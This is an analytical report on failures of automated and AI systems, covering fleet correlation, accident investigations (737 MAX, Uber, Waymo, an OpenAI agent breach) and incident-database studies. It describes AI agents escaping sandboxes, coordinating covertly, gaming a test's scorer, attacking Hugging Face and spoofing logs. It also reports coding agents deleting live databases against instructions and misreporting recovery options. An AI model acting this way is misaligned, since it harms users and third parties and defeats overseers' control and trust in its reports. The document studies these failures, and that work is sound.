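An organisation can also split its fleet between two designs. Suppose it has 500 machines of each, and all the machines of a design fail together on one day in 10,000. The average remains 0.1 failures a day. If the two designs fail independently, half the fleet fails on about one day in 5,000, which is twice as often as a fleet of one design would fail, but the whole fleet fails on only one day in 100 million. Testers also have to find the failure modes of two designs instead of one.

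The benefit depends on how different the designs are, and the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their designs differ. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on HELM. Most of the agreement therefore remained when the companies differed. One pair of models, from two companies with no publicly known link, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

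Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to tell which models differ. They collected answers to 100 open-ended requests and measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together, since compression programs save space by reusing repeated patterns. They then adjusted for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, shared errors on ten other tests fell from 0.167 for pairs with the most similar texts to 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no relation to shared errors. The result is a correlation, and they have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system fail less.

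Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms used language models to rank job applicants. The firms hired the best applicants when they all used recent, accurate models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did. Variety also did little to protect applicants from getting no interviews. If 20 firms each interviewed a randomly chosen quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

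### Repairing every copy at once

The strongest argument for identical machines is that their maker can repair them all together. Suppose 1,000 machines share a flaw, and each independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance a day of meeting the conditions that trigger it. The first failure occurs after about ten days. If the maker then needs 30 days to find and fix the flaw, about three more machines fail, and after that none do. If 1,000 people shared a misconception, someone would have to correct each of them, and some would forget the correction or never hear it.

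This advantage is large when the machines encounter the trigger one at a time. If they all encounter it at once, the repair arrives after all 1,000 have failed, so it can only prevent a recurrence. The maker also has to find the cause, which is still difficult when the machines are AI agents.

An update can itself make many machines fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world within hours. Makers can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and waiting, which works well for common faults. Suppose a maker with 1,000 machines tries an update on ten of them for a week. If the update makes one machine in ten fail each day, the trial will almost certainly reveal the fault. If it makes one in 10,000 fail each day, the trial has less than a 1% chance of revealing the fault, so the other 990 machines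 will almost certainly receive it too.

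## Accident investigations: four cases

Accident investigators start with a failure that has already happened and use recordings and interviews with the people involved to reconstruct the steps that led to the harm. Unlike experimenters, they do not choose the conditions, so they sometimes find a trigger that nobody had thought to test. The method works for simple machines, such as a function that moved an airliner's tail when one sensor reading passed a threshold, and investigators have also tried it on about 1,200 AI agents.

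### Boeing 737 MAX: one false reading

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly showed that the nose was pointing far too high.

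An aircraft stalls if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, which pilots have to prevent when flying by hand. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when this *angle of attack* was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the older models. If the angle passed a threshold during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

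MCAS covered perception, reasoning and action selection, each in a very simple form. The failure began in perception. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor in use on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

The pilots could move the tail back with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they stopped. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. They could also have cut power to the motor that moves the tail. Another crew had done this the day before, in the same aircraft with the same fault, and landed safely.

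In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in September 2019. Boeing had tested the movement in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that moved the tail also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to pick out the most urgent of several problems, and the Lion Air crew's manual did not explain MCAS.

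The Ethiopian crew had the instructions that authorities issued after the first crash, and they did cut the power to the tail. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The same faulty sensor would have caused false warnings in an older 737, but that aircraft had no MCAS to push its nose down. Boeing had therefore added a new kind of failure, and it had also overestimated the chance of recovery (*c* in the formula for expected harm).

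MCAS is a difficult case for the division Sparrow and colleagues draw between simple automation and complex autonomy. Like anti-lock brakes, it compared a sensor reading with a threshold, so by their account it should pose no new testing problem. They were partly right, because an ordinary simulator test could have revealed the danger if Boeing had included the false reading and all its effects. But a simple function can make a system much more dangerous when its safety depends on people whose response nobody has tested properly.

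### Uber: six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An ordinary driver would have had to see her, judge where she was going and brake or steer away. Uber had given all three tasks to software and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The car was going about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

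| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
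| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position does not show speed or direction, so the software had to start calculating her movement again after each new label. When a label lasted long enough for it to predict her path from her movement, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle and assumed she would follow her lane. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

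At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it treated the situation as an emergency, defined as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took over. Uber worried that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning during that second.

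After that second, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to, but only if that could prevent the collision completely. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limits make it possible to estimate when the car could still have stopped. A car travelling at 44.6 miles an hour (19.9 m/s) whose deceleration increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In that time it travels about 26 metres and slows to 15 m/s. It then needs another 15²/(2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres to stop, or 42 in all. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was nearly 50 metres away. If the software had predicted her path at that point, the car could probably have stopped within its normal limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 20 metres away,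 too close to stop within those limits.

The operator began looking down, towards where she had put her phone, about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had made such lapses more dangerous by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

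Uber had also set up the car, a Volvo, so that its built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with this braking on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

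The crash shows that automation can add new triggers for failure, because an attentive driver would rarely misjudge whether a person pushing a bicycle was crossing the road. It also shows that automation can make failures harder to recover from, since the software held off braking without alerting the only person who could still act.

### What IDA expected the cause to be

The table compares the explanations that Sparrow and colleagues had listed, and called speculative, with what the NTSB later found.

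| Possible explanation | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| The software mistook her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag | It misclassified her, but as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| It misjudged where she was on the road | The report describes no such error |
| It predicted that she would be out of the way in time | It predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
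| It recognised the hazard but left the response to the operator because of false alarms | This is close to what happened in the last 1.2 seconds |

Their last suggestion was a good guess, and they also linked the crash to news reports that Uber favoured a comfortable ride over caution. But their list does not include software that discards an object's history when its label changes. That fault lies between perception and reasoning. The sensors kept detecting Herzberg, but the software that predicted her path did not receive the earlier positions it needed.

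No single stage therefore explains the failure. The classification was wrong, the prediction was wrong partly as a result, and the rules for braking left too little time to correct either. Sparrow and colleagues wrote that until engineers could reduce both false alarms and missed hazards enough, the best design would generally not give the human driver "the smallest possible role". The NTSB's timeline supports this view, because Uber's operator had almost nothing to do for long periods but was the main protection in an emergency.

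### Waymo: a queue for confirmation

When a power cut turns off the traffic lights in San Francisco, drivers are supposed to treat each junction as a four-way stop and take turns, each judging when to go. Software makes that judgement in Waymo's driverless taxis, but the company had kept remote staff involved as a precaution. If the software could not determine with confidence whether to go at a dark signal, the car could send the staff a request and wait for them to confirm that it should proceed.

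A substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut off power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave more details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total does not measure how often cars were stuck at dark signals.

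According to the filing, requests rose far above their usual volume around 5 p.m., about five hours after the first signals failed. A queue can stay short for hours and then lengthen quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, most cars get a prompt answer. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to answer, even though the staff and the cars are working as they did before.

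Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., but some cars remained on the streets for a time. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire.

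Emergency dispatchers, who might have resolved these cases, also had to wait. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent over two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, Mass Transit (2026) reported.

In this case the cars recognised the dark signals and had a rule for them. The trouble arose in action selection, when the cars chose to wait for confirmation, partly because their world model contained too little information about the wider power cut. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars this context and reduces their requests for confirmation. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests.

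One cause slowed or stopped many cars at once, so the case shows how the reach of a failure can grow. Recovery also became harder, because the remote staff had the least time for each car when the most cars needed them. Waymo had designed the confirmation check during its early operations, when its fleet was smaller. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings argues that regulators should require backup remote operations for such emergencies. Koopman wants companies to prove that their cars could also cope with an earthquake.

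The evidence is weaker than in the Uber case because it comes mainly from the company and the city, which disagree about what is relevant. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, but firefighters who arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move one of the cars out of the way. Both accounts can be true if that car had stopped for another reason. The city admits that its records undercount such incidents and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

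Some numbers also changed as people repeated them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That is almost twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, and probably a misreading of the 1,593 stops as separate cars. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per car. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how far the queue exceeded what the staff could handle.

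The new blackout feature may prevent a repetition in another blackout, but not in other kinds of disruption. Waymo cars were involved in more gridlock during the celebrations of 4 July 2026, and Lurie then asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### OpenAI: agents that joined forces

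In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. A human security tester studies a target, looks for weaknesses and decides what to try, but also knows that another company's computers are off limits. OpenAI had handed the whole task to AI agents and relied on technical isolation to keep them within the bounds of the exercise.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to be isolated gained access to the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

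OpenAI asked outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an unauthorised shared board.

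According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, ExploitGym, within four hours, then spent days trying to get the program that scored them to accept the cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

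The agents failed mainly in their choice of actions. They could understand the test well enough to cheat on it, and they chose actions that would help them score well but nobody at OpenAI wanted. About 500 agents did not join the attack. One called another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Agents built on similar models therefore made different choices, whereas in a simple coherent failure they might all have made the same one. They also affected one another through the messages, so a discovery by one could change what hundreds of others did.

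The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned this when it asked to have some credentials revoked after an internal investigation and found that they had already been revoked.

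The behaviour behind the attack first emerged more than two months earlier, in May, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's technical account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI had weeks to act, compared with a few seconds for Uber's operator. The number of messages does not fully explain the delay. Reading all 70,000 at ten seconds each would take one person about 24 working days, but a supervisor who knew about the board would have needed to read only a few to see that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a way to detect the failure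 but was not using it where the agents were most likely to misbehave. It now plans to monitor the agents' written reasoning more closely, among other measures.

This was a new kind of failure, because one security tester working alone cannot form a group of hundreds. It also reached further, harming another company, and was hard to recover from, because OpenAI found out only after the attack was over.

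### What investigators can establish

A good investigation can show how one event led to another. Because the car had recorded each step, the NTSB could establish that Uber's software changed Herzberg's label, discarded her earlier positions and predicted the wrong path. It could then ask what would have happened if one step had been different, as Volvo did for the emergency braking in a simulation. Uber similarly said its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That claim is weaker evidence for the software's safety in general, because Uber's engineers already knew exactly which situation it had to handle.

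People can agree on the sequence of events behind an accident and still disagree about which one to call the cause. In the Uber crash, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Someone who designs driving software might reasonably put the software's discarding of Herzberg's earlier positions first, because they can fix that. Investigators can also disagree about the facts. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading on the second 737 MAX to crash, while the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

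The chain is also only as reliable as the records. Unlike an aircraft's flight recorder, which does not alter its own data, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze writes that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Investigators of AI agents therefore have to check whether the records are accurate before using them to explain what happened.

They also need time and access. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on Uber. Wijk and colleagues had six days, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The web version of their report gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, which still excludes May, when the behaviour emerged. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies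 would address its causes. METR expects such work to take weeks or months.

### Hindsight and selection

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known 19th-century war and asked them how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not been told, even when asked to ignore what they knew.

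An investigator can make the same mistake with warning signs. To judge whether OpenAI's staff should have acted on signs that look obvious now, an investigator would need to know how many similar signs came to nothing. Suppose five alerts preceded the attack. Ignoring them was careless if there were no others, but if there were 5,000 others, the company needed a better way to sort them, and telling staff to be more careful would have helped little. The explanations that Sparrow and colleagues wrote before the NTSB's report are useful partly because they record what informed people considered possible when they did not yet know the answer.

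Investigators also choose cases because something went badly wrong. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. An engineer who read only about Herzberg's death would learn much about detecting pedestrians but nothing about why other drivers kept hitting the test cars. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals also give an investigator little to explain, though they matter for judging how well its cars handle those signals.

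Investigators can easily miss successful recoveries. They reconstructed three 737 MAX flights on which MCAS responded to a false reading, and one of the three crews landed safely. They learned about that flight because the same aircraft crashed the next day, and would otherwise have had less reason to examine it. The three flights therefore do not show how often crews would recover.

An accident report alone is not enough to calculate a failure rate. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full lap. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths over that distance, so one death makes the fleet look far more dangerous than human drivers. But this comparison exaggerates the fleet's death rate because it counts only the route where somebody died and leaves out the miles driven elsewhere. A single death is also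 too little evidence for a precise estimate.

To estimate how often such accidents will happen, analysts have to combine the causal chain with other data. The US Federal Aviation Administration tried this after the Lion Air crash, and estimated that without a change to MCAS there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet. Peter DeFazio, who chaired a congressional inquiry, disclosed the estimate in December 2019. He said it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the same arithmetic would give about 150 crashes.

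## Incident collections: what changes as machines act more on their own

An accident investigation can explain one failure in detail. To compare hundreds of failures, researchers use public collections, whose editors record cases mainly from press reports. A typical entry is only a short summary with links, but the collections include many small failures that no official investigator would examine.

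Wang and colleagues used two of these collections to study how failures change when an AI system does more on its own. They drew their 12 failure modes from publicly reported incidents, whereas other lists of agents' failures come from experts' predictions or from traces of agents at work.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

When the researchers copied the collections on 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC Repository held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. To find the records about agents, they searched for 98 products by name, for the tag "agentic" and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 records. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and dropped 135 that did not concern a working agent, 52 in which the agent had not caused a failure, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people dealing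 with it, such as disputes over training data.

Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa. They classed an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each thing the system did, and as high autonomy if the system led the work while people only delegated, approved or watched. Of the 695 incidents, 453 were low autonomy and 242 were high.

Two of the researchers separately coded 139 incidents to check how closely they agreed. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 modes. These values are high, but the two had revised the definitions together more than 16 times, so other coders might agree less.

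The searches also missed some incidents. The researchers later found 23 in a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records outside the search results, and all 23 fitted the taxonomy. If that rate (8.2%) held across all 2,775 records, the searches missed about 228 incidents, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones in the two collections.

### Twelve modes at two levels of autonomy

The table groups the modes by when people encounter them. Each percentage is a share of all incidents at that level of autonomy. The columns add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several modes.

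| When | Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent works | Unclear role | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| | Unclear source of information | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| | Limited visibility | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| | Insufficient control | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| | Going beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| After an error | Undetected failure | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
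| | No time to intervene | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| | Failed intervention | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| | No effective repair | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Over long use | Drifting behaviour | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| | Overextended authority | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

When a system with little autonomy fails in use, the failure usually stays within one conversation or output. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio misled the people talking to them by claiming to be licensed therapists. ChatGPT invented newspaper articles and attributed them to real Guardian journalists, but a reader could look them up. A more autonomous bot built on GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers took hundreds of its comments for human ones. Amazon created product listings from independent retailers' websites without the retailers' knowledge, and shoppers had no sign that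 no merchant had checked the listings.

The other failure modes in this group change in a similar way. In Portland, one action was hidden from a couple when their Alexa sent a recording of their private conversation to someone they knew. The whole course of the work was hidden when a user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. Systems have also gone beyond what users requested. Playground AI lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted her photo to look more professional. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. Control can fail at either level of autonomy. A German man could not silence his Alexa from his phone at 2 a.m., and more autonomous agents have broken rules that people set in advance.

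After an error, the main difference is whether the system made a wrong statement or had already taken an action. Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an academic noticed after publication. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false accusation against a journalist three days after the accusation had been removed. The companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users objected. Lovable's agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went online with the flaw. When the agent OpenClaw began deleting a Meta employee's emails, she repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer, by which time it had deleted more than 200. Google's Antigravity wiped an entire disk partition while clearing the cache of one project.

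The last three modes take longer to develop. ChatGPT began calling people by first names they had never given it, and a Claude agent running an office vending business gave customers so many discounts over three weeks that the business went broke. Copilot kept showing the contents of code repositories after their owners had made them private, whereas Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's authority to change a live system. Dependency at low autonomy is mostly emotional, as when people become attached to companion chatbots. At high autonomy, people may stop supervising the system. A Tesla driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a fatal trip and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

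Agents with more autonomy can also harm people who never used them. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. But systems with little autonomy can cause serious harm too. A 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real.

### Replit: an order that nothing enforced

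In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told it to change nothing and, according to SaaStr, had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

Those warnings were Lemkin's only protection, because Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze and kept test data and live data in one database, which SaaStr had not realised. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr calls the false statement a lie, but also mentions a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

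Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its restore function. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures do not depend on the agent obeying an instruction, although SaaStr doubted that they amounted to a true freeze.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

Jer Crane describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how his company PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. The agent looked for a *token*, a key that programs use to identify themselves, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's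 hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the deletion happened and explains why nobody could cancel it. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The token also gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious, which may explain why Crane didn't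 know.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that Railway had separate disaster backups and recovered the database after Crane wrote his post, and that Crane confirmed he had his data back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. In their summary of the case, Wang and colleagues mention the deleted backups but not the recovery.

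Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its action even when something else caused it. If the explanation is correct, the agent's world model was wrong about what the volume was for.

### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's authority

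In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs stopped working for 13 hours in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that such agents received the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers would normally have required a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

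Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured an access role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also denied a claim that AI had been involved in a second outage at its cloud business. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

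As Amazon says, an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But an engineer asked to make a small repair would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, and a company may give people broad permissions because it expects them to hesitate. In its public statement, Amazon does not address why the agent chose to delete the environment.

Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off. But according to the newspaper's account, the engineers did not ask for a second approval, and Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the incident, so the agent may have had no check to bypass. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both the allegation and Amazon's denial.

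### Whether autonomy adds kinds of failure

All 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy usually changes a failure's form, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it, but less often its category. If they are right, more autonomous systems have mostly the same kinds of failure, but those failures spread further and are harder to undo.

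The result is weak evidence against new kinds of failure, however, because the researchers built the categories from incidents at both levels and merged cases that seemed to be the same breakdown. They call the overlap "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". Almost any new failure will fit into an old category if the categories are broad enough. One category, "no effective repair", contains both Copilot's repeated accusation and the wiped disk. An engineer would list these as two failure modes, since a filter on false statements would not protect a disk.

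Low-autonomy incidents also influenced the categories more, because the researchers began with a random sample of 200 incidents, of which about 130 would have been low autonomy. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. They also excluded failures that occur entirely among agents. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify for such a collection because it harmed people outside the group of agents, but the taxonomy has no category for hundreds of agents working together.

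A better test would have two teams work independently, one listing the failures in low-autonomy incidents and the other listing those in high-autonomy incidents. A third team could then count the failures that appear on only one list. Even this would not fully test IDA's claim, which is about handing a person's task to a machine. The low-autonomy incidents already involve machines, so they cannot show which failures a person doing the same work would have caused.

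The evidence on reach and recoverability is also limited, because it comes mostly from comparing descriptions of incidents. Nobody coded every case for how many people it harmed or whether anyone could reverse the harm. The share of incidents with no effective repair was 5% at low autonomy and 8% at high autonomy, a difference that could be due to chance. Both Lemkin and Crane eventually got their data back. High-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

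### Why 54 out of 60 is not a rate

Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a problem but had no time to stop it, 54 occurred at high autonomy. Calculating failure rates would require knowing how many tasks the systems at each level of autonomy carried out, including those that went well. The incident counts alone don't show that such failures are nine times as likely at high autonomy.

The mix of incidents in a collection also depends on the share of failures that reaches the press. Suppose 1,000 of these failures occur at high autonomy and 1,000 at low autonomy. If journalists report 54 of the first group, because a deleted database is newsworthy, and 6 of the second, then 54 of the 60 incidents in a collection built from press reports will involve high autonomy, even though the failures are equally common at both levels.

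This result also follows partly from how the researchers defined the two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in everything the system does and so usually has a chance to object. The figures still fit the idea that delegation leaves people less time to intervene.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a separate collection, shows how strongly the source of a record can affect a comparison. Among records in which an AI system took some action, actual harm occurred in 7 of 83 cases (8%) involving assistants and 32 of 59 (54%) involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records were weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, usually before anyone was harmed, compared with only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents.

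Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting the records so that every level of autonomy has the same mix of sources. When *The Agent Incident Registry* does this for its full catalogue, the steep rise disappears. The shares of records with actual harm become 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous systems to the most. These shares are rough because some combinations of source and autonomy contain only one or two records.

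### Yearly totals and press attention

Recorded AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which takes its figures from the AI Incident Database. The risk per use may still have fallen. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, for example, incidents per use would have dropped by almost half. The database's editors may also have found more cases because journalists wrote more about AI.

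A case from Railway shows how uneven this attention can be. Eleven days before Crane's database disappeared, another customer asked Railway to recover a deleted volume. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. That customer had run into the same hazard as Crane, whether a person or an agent had sent the command. Railway added the delay only after Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views within days.

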